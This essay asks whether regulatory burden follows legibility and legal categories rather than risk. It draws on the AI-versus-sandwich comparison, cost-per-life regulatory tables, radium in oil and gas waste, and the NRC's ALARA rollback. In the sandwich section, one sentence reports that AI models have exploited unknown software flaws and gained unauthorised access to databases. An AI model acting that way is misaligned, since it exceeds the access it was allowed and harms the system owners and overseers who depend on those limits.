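# Why Regulatory Burden Tracks Legibility and Existing Categories Rather Than Risk

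## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Risk regulation is the body of law through which governments try to prevent harm from products and activities, including rules on testing new medicines, inspecting restaurants and licensing nuclear power stations. Critics have long objected that the strictest rules often do not apply to the most dangerous things, and that some nearly harmless things need permits and inspections while some dangerous new ones face hardly any rules. One explanation is that rules fall most heavily on things that officials can easily see and that statutes already name.

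The best-known recent version of the complaint concerns artificial intelligence. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He told Euronews in December 2025 that AI in the United States is "less regulated than sandwiches" (Davies, 2025, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*). *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (Tech Brew, 2025) reports a longer version. Tegmark said that someone who wants to open a sandwich shop near Times Square needs a health inspector to check the kitchen before selling the first sandwich, whereas someone who wants to release a superintelligence needs nobody's approval. Others have since made similar comparisons. Microsoft's president compared AI with a carton of milk (Dent, 2026, *Microsoft's president says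 AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*), and Ritchie makes the sandwich comparison for Britain in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

### Checking the sandwich shop

NYC Business' *Food Service Establishment Permit* lists what the owner of such a shop in New York City has to do. The owner applies for a permit, which costs $280 for most establishments and expires after a year. The application must include proof of staff insurance and sales tax registration. A supervising manager must pass a food protection course and be on the premises at all times, and the building needs a certificate of occupancy. An inspector comes once a year without warning, and violations bring fines.

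Tegmark has one detail wrong, because a shop in Times Square may open 22 days after its owner applies, even if no inspector has come. His account holds elsewhere in the same state. In Westchester County, just north of the city, the Department of Health's *Notice to Applicants* warns of closure and fines for any food business that opens before its inspection. The Erie County Department of Health lets a business operate only after a satisfactory inspection. The rules vary because states, cities and counties make them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a Food Code, most recently in 2026, but only as a model for those authorities to adopt or adapt.

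The other half of the comparison concerns companies that develop frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. No federal statute requires these companies to pass a safety test or get a licence before they release a model in the United States. The executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made early government access to new models voluntary and disclaimed any power to create a licence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026), and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois (Ziosi,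 *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

So Tegmark's phrase "basically not regulated at all" was an overstatement by late 2026, and it had always left out lawsuits, which are also a burden the law imposes. But unlike the deli owner, the frontier developer still does not need permission.

Even in this form, the comparison only counts rules per activity. It leaves out risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, with rare and very large harms included. A careless deli can poison its customers. For AI, Davies quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that he was looking for proof that companies can cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level he cited for nuclear reactors. Russell added that the companies admit the risk could be as high as one in three. Ritchie collects similar statements from company heads, including Elon Musk's estimate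 of a 20% chance of "annihilation". These numbers are personal judgements, and unlike estimates of food poisoning, they can't be checked against a record of past cases. The evidence for smaller harms is firmer. Ziosi reports that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases.

The sandwich remark therefore depends on the unargued premise that frontier AI is far more dangerous than sandwiches. Anyone who rejects that premise can reply that a low-risk industry should have few rules.

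### How a law comes to apply to a thing

A law comes to apply to a particular thing in four steps, which the deli illustrates. First, the law defines a category of things. New York City's category is the "food service establishment", a place that gives people food, whether for money or free, and it includes church kitchens and senior centres. Second, a trigger brings a member of the category under the law. For the deli the trigger is opening for business; in other laws it is a sale, an entry on a list or the receipt of federal money. Third, the owner has duties, such as the permit and the trained manager. Fourth, the city enforces those duties through the unannounced visit and the fine.

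Risk is not one of the steps. A family that makes the same ham sandwiches at home faces the same danger from a warm refrigerator but needs no permit. Legislators may well have considered risk when they defined the category, and officials can consider it again afterwards. Erie County, for example, sets the number of inspections a shop gets each year, with a minimum of one or two, by the risk it assigns to that shop. But officials can do this only for what falls inside the category. There is a gap when a case involves a harm that legislators wrote a law to prevent but triggers neither that law nor any other.

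Tegmark told Tech Brew that the solution was to stop giving AI companies "exemptions that no other companies get". An exemption removes something from a category it would otherwise belong to. Congress has not enacted a comprehensive AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), so there is no general federal category from which it could have exempted anyone. Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, relays a thought experiment. If companies were breeding new organisms that could already match humans at many tasks, would governments leave those companies as free as they leave AI developers? The abilities are the same in both cases, and only the kind of thing differs. This appeal to intuition doesn't prove what legislators would do, but a reader who expects stricter treatment for the organisms has accepted that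 category matters separately from risk.

### Screening, standard-setting and the advantage of age

Two laws may cover equally dangerous things and still impose very different burdens, depending on who has to act first. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Peter Huber (1983) distinguished two procedures. Under screening, nobody may sell or do the thing until an authority approves it. Under standard-setting, people go ahead, and the authority may later show that the thing is harmful and limit it. His example of screening was the FDA, which has to approve new food additives. His example of standard-setting was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which limits workers' exposure to chemicals sometimes closely related to those additives.

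The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a thing is safe. An applicant to a screening agency carries the burden of proof, and the agency may refuse approval because the evidence is inconclusive. A standard-setting agency carries the burden itself, and a court can strike down its rule if the evidence is thin. In a 1980 case about workplace benzene, the US Supreme Court held that OSHA had to show a "significant risk" before it could impose a limit.

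Whoever bears the burden of proof pays for the research. In Huber's hypothetical example, a pesticide maker must spend $20 million on tests to get a licence but expects to earn $19 million from sales, so it never applies, even if the pesticide is harmless. Under standard-setting, the agency pays for the research, and the industry avoids the cost of complying for as long as the rule is delayed. Standard-setting laws also tend to limit what an agency may demand. OSHA estimated that its cotton dust rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1981, would still leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease. The agency did not set a stricter rule because a stricter one would have cost the industry too much.

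Huber found that Congress mostly sets standards for old things and screens new ones. Lawyers call exempting the old ones from screening "grandfathering." New pesticides had to pass a screen while most old ones stayed on the market, and the law on toxic chemicals made the same distinction. In the late 1950s, the FDA asked scientists which familiar food substances they considered harmless, and those substances became "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), exempt from the screening of additives. The exemption now covers far more than old ingredients. Under the rules described in FDA's *Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables* (2026), a company may decide for itself that a new substance is GRAS and put it in food without notifying the agency, though the FDA planned to propose mandatory notice in 2026.

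Huber argued against screening on the grounds that it keeps out new products that might be safer than the old ones they would replace, and that regulators who act early cannot yet know what benefits they are giving up. His objection applies to Tegmark's proposal for "an FDA for AI", which is screening in Huber's sense. Cirrone (2026) reports in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* that Tegmark was still asking for it in September 2026. The proposal is much stricter than the rule for a New York deli, which may open on the 23rd day even if no one has looked at it. Current American law on frontier models is weaker than either of Huber's procedures. No agency approves models, and Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

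This fits Huber's pattern poorly. Frontier models are very new, so the pattern predicts that Congress would screen them. The most likely explanation is that the pattern covers new members of an existing category but not things that have no category yet. Congress set up screening for new pesticides long ago, but it has no such process for language models. It did create one for nuclear power, which also had no predecessor, so the lack of a category may not be permanent.

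### Legibility

A category is of little use to officials who cannot tell what belongs in it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott uses the word legibility for how easily an authority can see, name, count and check a thing. One of his examples is the French tax on doors and windows, which dates from the 1790s. Officials would have had to go inside houses to measure their size, but an assessor could count the openings from the street, and larger houses usually had more of them. Householders responded by building with as few openings as possible, and Scott writes that the health of country people suffered for generations.

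The number of windows was a proxy, a measurable feature that a rule uses in place of what lawmakers care about. California's SB 53 also uses a proxy, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a figure that stands in for dangerous ability. The state's Department of Technology must also review the act's definitions every year and consider whether people outside the company can verify them, so legislators have in effect written a preference for legibility into the law.

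A deli is very legible to regulators because it has a street address and an inspector can quickly read the temperature of its refrigerator. A chatbot on sale to the public is fairly legible too, since any official can try it. A training run, or a model that only the developer's own staff use, is visible mainly to the company unless a law requires the company to report it.

### A version of the claim that can fail

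The claim to test is that regulatory burden depends more on legibility and existing categories than on risk. Regulatory burden means what the law makes someone do or pay before and while acting. Sorting activities by high or low risk and high or low burden gives four cells.

| | Heavy burden | Light burden |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Rules match risk. Example: a nuclear power plant, which needs a licence to operate. | Mismatch. Supports the claim if the thing is hard to see or fits no category. |
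| **Low risk** | Mismatch. Supports the claim if the thing is easy to see and fits an old category. | Rules match risk. Example: a personal blog. |

The claim would be false if nearly everything fell into the two matching cells. Mismatches alone do not make it true, because they can have other causes. For example, a coal plant's chimney is visible for miles and air pollution law has a category for it, yet Huber's old sources of pollution got easier terms than new ones because of their age and because their owners would have fought the cost. This case shows that burden can depart from risk, but it counts against legibility as the reason. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a dangerous thing that was hard to see and had no category, but was soon heavily regulated.

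If the claim holds for AI, rules will fall on visible consumer products and miss the development of frontier models. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. If Congress enacted the power to block, frontier development would move into the cell for high risk and heavy burden, contrary to the prediction.

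Placing things in the grid takes judgement about both risk and burden. Someone who thinks Russell's and Musk's fears are fantasy will put frontier development in the low-risk row, where light rules are unsurprising. Whether a burden counts as heavy depends on the comparison. A $280 permit and a three-week wait are light beside a pesticide maker's $20 million in tests, so the deli probably belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, with the blog. Tegmark's example is therefore poor evidence that harmless things face excessive rules. If one accepts his view of the danger, it illustrates the top right-hand cell, where risk is high and rules are light.

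Well-known examples also cannot show how often rules fail to fit the danger. Radium in drilling waste, genetically engineered petunias and onion futures are familiar to people who study regulation because somebody complained about a mismatch, while thousands of products with roughly suitable rules never prompted an article. Such cases can show in detail how a mismatch arises, which trigger failed and who noticed. To estimate how common mismatches are, a researcher would have to list hazards without knowing beforehand which of them had badly fitting rules.

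## Attempts to measure whether rules follow risk

To avoid relying on complaints, economists have collected as many safety rules as they can, divided each rule's cost by the number of deaths it prevents, and compared the results. If regulatory burden followed risk closely, the cost per death prevented would be about the same for every rule. In the best-known comparisons it varies by a factor of a thousand or more, although some of that spread comes from how the analysts compiled their lists.

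Dividing a programme's cost by the number of lives it saves also spares the analyst from deciding what a life is worth. Graham and Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes and found that 24 put a monetary value on a life. Fifteen of those used the victim's lost earnings, a method that assigns almost no value to the lives of retired people. The other 11 studies gave the cost per life saved and let readers decide what a life is worth.

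### Morrall's table

John Morrall was an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews new federal rules. His 1986 paper *A Review of the Record* covers 44 rules meant to prevent deaths, all those for which he could find reasonably complete figures on risk, benefit and cost. The rules came from seven agencies. Twenty-six were final, ten were still proposals, and agencies had rejected the other eight.

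Morrall mostly used the agencies' own forecasts from the time of the decision, but he changed some of them. Where an agency had relied on the highest of several risk estimates, he took a middle one or the one that looked most reliable, and in 12 cases he used published studies instead. He often cut the assumed effectiveness of accident rules from 100% to about 50%. He generally left the cost estimates alone. He counted 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life saved. He also discounted future costs and benefits by 10% a year, which later became one of the main points of dispute.

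The rules addressed very different levels of risk. Some OSHA rules covered workers who faced a yearly risk of death of 1 or 2 in 1,000, while one aircraft rule addressed a risk of 2 in 100 million. The FDA's proposed ban on Orange No. 17, a cosmetic dye, would have saved one life in 2,000 years, but Morrall left it out because he had no cost figures for it. Agencies expected the 26 final rules to save 5,381 lives a year. Four rules on car design, including collapsible steering columns and automatic restraints, accounted for 4,030 of those.

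Costs varied just as widely. The median final rule cost $2 million per life saved. OSHA's arsenic standard cost nearly 1,000 times as much per life as the steering column rule, and the last entry on the list, a proposed OSHA rule on formaldehyde, would have cost $72 billion per life. Morrall compared these costs with estimates from 16 studies of how much money people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk, for example through higher wages in dangerous jobs. The estimates ran from $400,000 to $9.7 million per life. By that standard, about half of the final rules were worth their cost, and ten others, at $19 million or more per life, very probably were not.

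The clearest pattern was that rules against cancer cost far more per life saved than rules against accidents. Leaving out the rejected rules, Morrall found a median cost per life saved of $500,000 for the 17 accident rules and $37.6 million for the 19 cancer rules. He attributed much of the difference to the statutes. Accident laws usually limit agencies to requiring what is "reasonable" or "practicable", while many health laws require them to aim for absolute or nearly absolute protection. The Delaney clause, for example, forbids food additives that cause cancer.

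This is good evidence that regulatory burden tracks existing categories. The statute that covers a hazard largely determines how much an agency will make people spend on it, and the number of deaths matters less. The evidence that burden tracks legibility is weaker. Officials can count road deaths but can rarely tell which cancers a particular chemical caused, yet the cancer rules cost far more per life saved. However, a chemical is easy to name and to measure in factory air, so the hazard may be legible even if the harm is hard to trace.

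Morrall acknowledged that his ranking could prove only so much, because a sensible government would not spend in proportion to danger. He pointed out that it might be right to regulate bee stings and leave heart attacks alone if bee stings were cheap to prevent. His figures are also averages, which hide mismatches between where a rule saves lives and where its costs fall. OSHA's proposed rule on explosive grain dust looked reasonable overall, but most of the lives it would save were at large export elevators, while most of the cost would fall on small country ones.

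### Cost per year of life

Morrall's table counts saving a child and saving an 85-year-old as one life each. Later analysts preferred to count the years of life that a measure adds. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures, including vaccination, advice to stop smoking and limits on benzene. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances.

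In an account for the think tank NCPA, Tengs gave the example of plants that refine phosphorus, which spend $2.8 million a year on limiting radioactive emissions. This saves at most one life each decade, at a cost of $28 million over the ten years. Tengs put the cost at $5.4 million per year of life, which implies that she counted about five years of life for each person saved.

The numbers are so low partly because of discounting, which shrinks a benefit by a fixed percentage for every year before it arrives. If the plants spend the $28 million today and prevent a cancer that would have killed someone 20 years from now and shortened their life by 15 years, the cost per year of life saved depends heavily on the discount rate.

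| Yearly discount rate | Years of life counted | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | $1.9 million |
| 3% | 6.6 | $4.2 million |
| 5% (used by Tengs) | 3.9 | $7.2 million |
| 10% (used by Morrall) | 1.1 | $25 million |

The plants and the cancer are the same in every row, but the cost rises about thirteenfold. Discounting affects accident rules much less. If a guard rail saves a 35-year-old today who then lives another 42 years, moving from no discounting to 10% makes each year of life look only about four times as expensive. Cancers take decades to appear and mostly strike old people, so some of the gap between cancer and accident rules comes from discounting.

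In 1996 Tengs and her supervisor John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, estimated what the country could gain by spending its lifesaving money differently. They kept the 185 measures with national data and asked experts how widely each was already used. They estimated that shifting the same spending to the cheapest ways of saving lives would save another 60,200 people a year, or that the country could save as many people as before and spend $31.1 billion less. Graham called the lost lives "statistical murder". In 2001 he became head of the OMB office where Morrall had done his study.

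### The dispute over the tables

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, examined Morrall's table in 1998. According to a reply by the legal scholar John Donohue, *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, she showed that Morrall had documented some of his estimates poorly, that he was consistently less optimistic than the agencies, and that agencies had withdrawn or never adopted several of the worst rules. After correcting for these problems, she counted 11 of the 44 rules as too expensive instead of 22, and only two when she also stopped discounting.

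The complaint that Morrall's table included rules that never took effect applies more to people who quoted the table than to Morrall himself. He marked every rule as final, proposed or rejected, and reported a median cost per life saved of $289 million for rejected rules and $2 million for final ones. Agencies had therefore already dropped many of the most wasteful ideas. The $72 billion formaldehyde rule was only a proposal when he listed it, but critics of government often presented it as an actual cost of regulation.

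The objection is much more damaging to the estimate of 60,200 lives. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, traced the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 into effect. Ten were bans on asbestos products that EPA never issued, and another 21 were asbestos bans that a court struck down in 1991. Yet Tengs told a Senate committee that she and Graham had assumed that only 20 of the 185 were not in use at all. They must therefore have treated at least 59 controls that nobody required as if companies were already paying for them, and counted the lives that this nonexistent spending could save elsewhere.

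Tengs answered that, according to the experts she consulted, companies might have adopted some of the controls anyway. This seems unlikely for measures that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved and bring the company no return. Heinzerling also found the same control listed several times with different costs; the phosphorus plants, for example, appeared five times.

Even if one accepts the total of 60,000 extra lives, very little of it concerns regulation. Over half of those lives came from medicine, about 5% from toxic substances, and less than 2% from moving money within EPA. Richard Parker, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, reached a similar view in *Grading the Government* after examining three of these tables in 2003. In a summary for the Center for American Progress, he wrote that two of the 185 measures accounted for two-thirds of the 60,000 lives, and nine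 for 95%. Tengs told the Senate that she and Graham had not analysed the output of the regulatory system. Their estimate shows that doctors and patients miss some cheap ways of saving lives, but it is almost no evidence of whether rules follow risk.

The argument over discounting is harder to settle. Tengs defended it by saying that without it a government would never save anyone now, since it could always bank the money and save more people later. Heinzerling replied that lives do not earn interest, that saving them may become more expensive, and that nobody can go back in 30 years to prevent pollution released today. Donohue accepted that 10% was too high but thought zero was just as misleading, and argued for a lower, positive rate. By his account of Heinzerling's figures, nine of Morrall's 22 unfavorable verdicts depend on the discount rate. Even the 11 that survive her other corrections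 would be a quarter of the sample, which Donohue called an interesting finding but hardly a "ringing endorsement" of regulators.

Critics also objected to what the analysts left out. Tengs and Graham did not count the benefits of preventing nonfatal illnesses or protecting wildlife and rivers, though Morrall converted some injuries and illnesses into an equivalent number of lives. The economist Robert Hahn compiled a third table, of 136 major rules, and reported that more than half of those issued since 1981 failed a cost-benefit test. Parker obtained the spreadsheet and found that it listed 41 of the rules as having zero benefit, including one that protected 3.9 million farm workers from pesticide poisoning.

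Defenders of the tables have mostly not denied making these adjustments. According to Parker (2006), in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement*, they reply that the adjustments were justified as policy, that the changes to the results were small, and that no better method existed. If the adjustments were justified as policy, then the tables include the analyst's own policy judgements. The second reply is plausible for the gap between accident and cancer rules, which would still be large if it were halved or quartered.

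More recent work has mostly changed the measures used to judge rules. In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) updated the cost cutoff above which they expect a rule to cause more deaths than it prevents, because money spent on compliance can't be spent on other things that keep people healthy. Environmental rules also look better than they did when Morrall studied them. He found that EPA had issued only one rule expected to save many lives, a limit on chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water. According to The American Prospect, reductions in fine particles in the air later accounted for more than half of all the benefits that federal agencies calculated over a decade. Assessments of environmental regulation therefore depend a good deal on which rules and years an analyst includes.

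It's also unclear how much this analysis influences the rules. Hahn and Tetlock, in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, called the relationship between analysis and policy decisions "tenuous". Agencies may have had good risk estimates and still regulated for other reasons.

### Hazards without a row

Morrall could only include a hazard if some agency had at least proposed a rule about it. Parker calls this a built-in bias, because most of the tables can show rules that are too strict but not rules that are too lenient or missing. The tables therefore test only one side of the claim, since they can show heavy burdens on small risks but leave out dangerous things that no agency has tried to regulate.

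Tengs and Graham came closest to filling the gap, since they included measures that no agency had adopted. Heinzerling notes that the only large missed opportunity they identified among toxic substances was removing radon from homes. Nobody can see or smell radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground, and EPA has no company to send a permit form to. Radon is only one case, but it fits the prediction that hard-to-see hazards outside the usual categories escape regulation.

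Rules that produce information also score badly. The rules Hahn scored at zero included a requirement that factories publicly report their releases of toxic chemicals. In comments to OMB, Parker (2005) argued that nobody can put a sensible figure on the benefit of reporting and permit rules, because too many steps lie between the report and any life it saves. Yet governments use such rules to make hazards legible. California's SB 53, which requires published frameworks and incident reports, would probably get a zero in a table like Hahn's.

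Rare disasters are missing for a different reason. Morrall's seven agencies did not include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although nuclear power has some of the heaviest rules in the country. Including reactors would require an estimate of the yearly chance of a meltdown, and accident records are too short to provide one. The expected death toll therefore depends heavily on a guess. If an accident that kills ten million people has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, it causes ten expected deaths a year, fewer than several of the car rules prevent. If the chance is one in a thousand, the figure is 10,000 a year, more than all of Morrall's final rules prevent together.

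Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, point out that economists once used the word "risk" only for probabilities that people could estimate precisely, and called everything else "uncertainty". Most analysts have dropped the distinction, but these tables mostly cover risk in the older sense. Discounting can also make harms far in the future nearly disappear from them. Heinzerling calculated that at a 5% discount rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. At 1%, they count for nearly seven million.

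Officials can lack evidence about even an ordinary poison when they first have to decide about it. Heinzerling and two colleagues argued in 2004 that OSHA's 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic and causes liver cancer, would have failed a cost-benefit test. In *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Carlin, an EPA economist who defends such tests, conceded that they might be right. Industry had overstated the cost of controls, and OSHA did not yet have enough evidence to describe the benefits fully. Carlin thought the same limit would probably pass with the data available 30 years later.

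## Radium: strict rules for nuclear licensees, few for oil and gas waste

The cost-per-life tables compared unlike hazards, which leaves their results open to dispute. Radium allows a better test, because federal law treats the same substance very differently depending on who has it and why. Radium is a radioactive metal that forms as uranium in rock decays. Its radiation raises the risk of cancer, and half of it remains after 1,600 years. Laboratories measure radium in water in picocuries per litre (pCi/L), the rate at which its atoms decay in each litre, whether the water comes from a uranium mill or a gas well.

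### What the Atomic Energy Act covers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 regulates three classes of material, not radioactivity in general, and Congress defined those classes with bombs and reactors in mind. Source material is uranium and thorium, which companies make into nuclear fuel. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction. Byproduct material originally meant anything that became radioactive while someone was making or using special nuclear material, such as cobalt-60 from a reactor.

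A person who holds any of these usually needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 40 "Agreement States" that have taken over licensing from it. The NRC puts the number of such licences at more than 18,000, and it administers about a tenth of them.

Natural radium fitted none of the three classes. It occurs in all uranium ores, but it is neither uranium nor thorium, and it was not made in a reactor. Manufacturers put it in toothpaste, hair tonic and health elixirs in the early twentieth century, and later in the glowing paint on watches and aircraft dials. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority over it until 2005, according to the commission's *Requirements for Expanded Definition of Byproduct Material* (2007). States regulated it instead. The 34 Agreement States of the time mostly treated radium like any other radioactive material, but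 regulation in the other 16 states varied widely, and four had no programme.

Congress partly fixed this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Byproduct Material* sets out the new definition, which adds any "discrete source" of radium-226, the most common form of the metal, that someone produces or extracts "for use for a commercial, medical, or research activity". An industrial gauge containing radium qualifies, but radium in drilling waste does not, because it is spread through water and sludge and drillers don't extract it for use. Likewise, the NRC licenses exports of discrete sources, while the Department of Commerce controls exports of other radium.

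Whether the act covers waste containing radium depends partly on why a company processed the material. Byproduct material also includes the waste from ore that a company processes "primarily for its source material content", meaning its uranium or thorium. The act therefore covers radium-bearing waste from milling ore for uranium, but not radium-bearing waste from drilling for gas.

There is a sensible reason to single out discrete sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency lists quantities of 26 radioactive substances, including radium-226, that could kill or permanently injure someone who handled them briefly without protection. Congress was also concerned about national security, and a sealed source is far easier to steal than a pond of brine. The 2005 definition follows the risk of a sudden, large dose fairly well, but it leaves out the risk of small doses over many years from very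 large amounts of weakly radioactive waste.

The NRC does count natural radium at sites that already have a licence. Even before 2005, licensees had to include radiation from such sources in their workers' recorded doses. OSHA's radiation rules for other workplaces give gas workers some federal protection, but they don't cover where the waste goes.

### The hazardous-waste exemption

A second federal law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, might have covered the waste. Its Subtitle C has strict rules for hazardous waste, and its Subtitle D has looser ones for ordinary solid waste. In December 1978 EPA proposed lighter treatment for six "special wastes", including drilling muds and the brine that comes up with oil. According to the Louisiana Office of Conservation's *RCRA Exempt & Non-Exempt Waste*, EPA did so because it thought these large-volume wastes were less toxic than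 the others it meant to regulate.

Congress went further in 1980, when the Bentsen amendment exempted oil and gas waste from the hazardous-waste rules (Subtitle C) until EPA had studied it, according to the agency's *Legislative and Regulatory Timeline for Crude Oil and Natural Gas Waste*. EPA missed its 1983 deadline and delivered a three-volume report in December 1987. The abstract of *EPA's program for management of crude oil and natural gas exploration, development* lists the report's evidence as waste samples, risk models, cases of actual damage and cost estimates. In July 1988 the agency concluded that regulation under Subtitle C was not warranted, and the temporary exemption became lasting. It covers drilling fluids, produced water (the water that comes up with oil or gas) and other waste from exploration and production. EPA (1993) later clarified how the exemption applied to service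 companies, gas plants and pipelines, without changing its scope.

The exemption depends on where waste comes from, not what it contains. It affects radium only indirectly, because EPA's standard tests for hazardous waste cover flammability, corrosiveness, reactivity and toxic chemicals, not radioactivity. Without the exemption, some drilling waste would have fallen under Subtitle C because of its other contents, and the radium in it would have gone to better-controlled disposal sites.

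This history supports the claim about categories but not the one about legibility. Oil and gas waste was legible to the federal government, since EPA had a name for it, sampled it and wrote three volumes about it. Officials did not apply the strict rules to it because Congress had put it in a separate category and because they judged, after study, that the rules would not be worth it. The industry's influence may also have mattered, since Lloyd Bentsen was a senator from Texas. Officials could see this mismatch, as they could when old coal plants got easier terms than new ones.

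EPA reconsidered the question after a December 2016 consent decree settled a lawsuit. In April 2019 it decided that the federal Subtitle D rules for this waste did not need revising either. A news summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Oil And Gas* reports that the agency acknowledged that spills can cause harm and that the volume of waste had soared with the drilling boom, but agreed with the industry that the states were regulating the waste adequately. Aaron Mintzes of the environmental group Earthworks called it "magical thinking" to deem the waste nonhazardous.

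### How much radium is in the water

The boom came from hydraulic fracturing, in which companies pump fluid into shale to crack it and release the gas. One of the largest sources is the Marcellus Shale, which lies under Pennsylvania, New York and neighbouring states. *Radium content of oil- and gas-field produced waters in the northern Appalachian Basin* (Rowan, Engle and colleagues, 2011), a US Geological Survey report, combines published measurements of radium in produced water from Pennsylvania and New York with new ones from six wells. The older data came from sandstone and limestone, and the newer data almost entirely from the Marcellus.

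According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Radium-226*, water that a nuclear licensee releases into the environment may contain up to 60 pCi/L of radium-226, and water it sends to a sewer may average up to 600 pCi/L over a month. The federal limit for drinking water is 5 pCi/L for radium-226 and radium-228 together. The ratios below are the measurements divided by these limits.

| | Marcellus, median | Marcellus, highest | Other rock, median | Other rock, highest |
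|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium (pCi/L) | 2,460 | 18,000 | 734 | 6,700 |
| Multiple of the drinking-water limit (5) | 492 | 3,600 | 147 | 1,340 |
| Multiple of the licensee limit for releases to water (60) | 41 | 300 | 12 | 112 |
| Multiple of the licensee limit for sewers (600) | 4 | 30 | 1.2 | 11 |

If the Geological Survey's figures count both forms of radium, they slightly overstate how far the water exceeds the licensee limits, which are for radium-226 alone. The ratio of radium-228 to radium-226 in Marcellus water was generally below 0.3, so the median for radium-226 would still be more than 30 times the release limit.

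More importantly, the table describes water as it comes out of the ground. Nobody drinks it in that state, and a company that reuses it or pumps it back underground releases none of it to a river. The multiples show how much treatment or dilution the water would need before a nuclear licensee could legally release it. For typical Marcellus water, that means removing about 98% of the radium or mixing each litre with 40 litres of clean water.

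The figures for other rock are lower but still well above the limits, and they date from the 1990s and earlier, so the mismatch is older than the shale boom. Fracturing made it bigger by producing more water with more radium in it.

Treatment doesn't destroy the radium, which ends up in sludge. Oil & Gas Journal's *Study finds Marcellus NORM exposure risks low* (NORM is naturally occurring radioactive material) explains that sludge with too much radium cannot go to an ordinary landfill, which makes disposal more expensive. In 2012 a General Electric research centre, working for a contractor to the Department of Energy, looked for a way to turn produced water into distilled water and road salt while keeping the sludge below 25 picocuries per gram. It concluded that a modified form of lime-soda softening, a common water treatment, would be the cheapest method. A limit per gram is another proxy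 for risk, because the same radium in twice as much sludge has half the concentration and may qualify for the cheaper landfill.

EPA notes that many states had been updating their laws on the waste as fracturing spread, and that the federal Bureau of Land Management regulates drilling on federal land. EPA reviewed the state rules on waste pits and storage tanks that were in force in March 2014 in 26 of the 33 gas-producing states.

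### "As low as reasonably achievable"

Federal law also requires nuclear licensees to keep doses below fixed limits, which are 100 millirem (mrem) a year for members of the public and 5,000 for workers, and to keep reducing doses below those limits as far as is reasonable. It imposes no such duty on drillers for the radium in their waste. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) describes the principle of continued reduction, known as ALARA for "as low as reasonably achievable", and its scientific basis, the linear no-threshold model. This model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe, so every reduction has some value.

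ALARA dates from 1971, and the government is now trying to remove it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, as part of a plan to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). In July 2026 the NRC published its own proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, which cites the energy demands of artificial intelligence as one reason for urgency.

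The proposal would keep the dose limits but replace the duty to reduce doses below them with specific actions at specific doses. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) explains the main changes. The level above which a licensee must consider reducing its releases into the environment would rise from 10 mrem a year to 25. A licensee that found reductions too expensive could propose a higher level for itself, up to 100 mrem. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed under that limit.

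The NRC estimates that the change from 10 to 25 mrem raises the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 to 9 in 10,000 for someone who receives the full dose. It expects the whole proposal to save the industry $9.5 million a year, and the agency and the states about $1 million more. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, called the savings "quite small" and said they could disappear if workers asked for higher pay in return for higher doses.

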